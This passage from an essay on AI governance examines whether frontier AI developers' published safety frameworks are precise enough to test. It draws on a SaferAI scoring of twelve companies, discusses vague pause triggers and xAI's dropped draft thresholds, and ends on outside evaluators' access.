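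Even when both the developer and its rivals change their behaviour, some of the rivals' response may be a by-product of constraint. A rival might slow down soon after publication, before the developer has had to do anything, because it expects the developer to keep its word to avoid embarrassment. To find out, an auditor could ask the rival's managers what they think the developer would have done if it had kept the same plan private. Managers who think it would have raced are relying on publication to constrain it, while those who think it would have waited anyway have learned something about the developer itself from the plan.

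### Are today's plans precise enough to test?

These tests will work only if observers can agree on whether a trigger has occurred and what the developer promised to do about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from practices in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices from the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

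These scores cover much more than precision, including staff training and board oversight, so a framework can score low and still be precise enough to test. The results on individual criteria are more useful. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk, and many relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempted jailbreaks.

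Plans to pause were weak too. No company scored above 50% on its policy for halting development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". xAI could either keep the system running or shut it down without breaking that promise, so observers couldn't tell from its choice whether the promise had constrained it.

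Vague triggers would also make real effects harder to detect. In the opening example, rivals matched announced restraint 50% of the time and unannounced restraint 30% of the time. If observers misjudged one event in five, the measured rates would be 50% and 38%. Researchers would then need about 270 events of each kind to detect the difference, instead of 93. That error rate is plausible, since the two researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed on about a quarter of their yes-or-no answers.

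A few commitments were precise enough to check. The Korean company Naver planned to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever their performance increased sixfold. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could see that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the document in which developers usually report evaluation results, although it had promised to share them.

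xAI also provides a possible case for the test of late revisions. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, released in August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds. The timing looks bad, but xAI had never adopted the draft as its policy, and outsiders don't know when or why it removed the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, which would help researchers tell a correction from an escape.

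The scores have some weaknesses. They depend on the judgement of Stelling and colleagues, and they measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so they don't reflect its February 2026 rewrite or its public goals with dates.

If researchers tested most of these frameworks and found no effect, they would learn that vague plans do little, but not what precise plans could do. They would learn more by starting with a narrow plan, such as one not to start training before a given date. They would also need access to internal records and permission to publish the results. None of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic, whose findings the company can't veto, are probably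 the outsiders best placed to compare a developer's private plans with its public ones.
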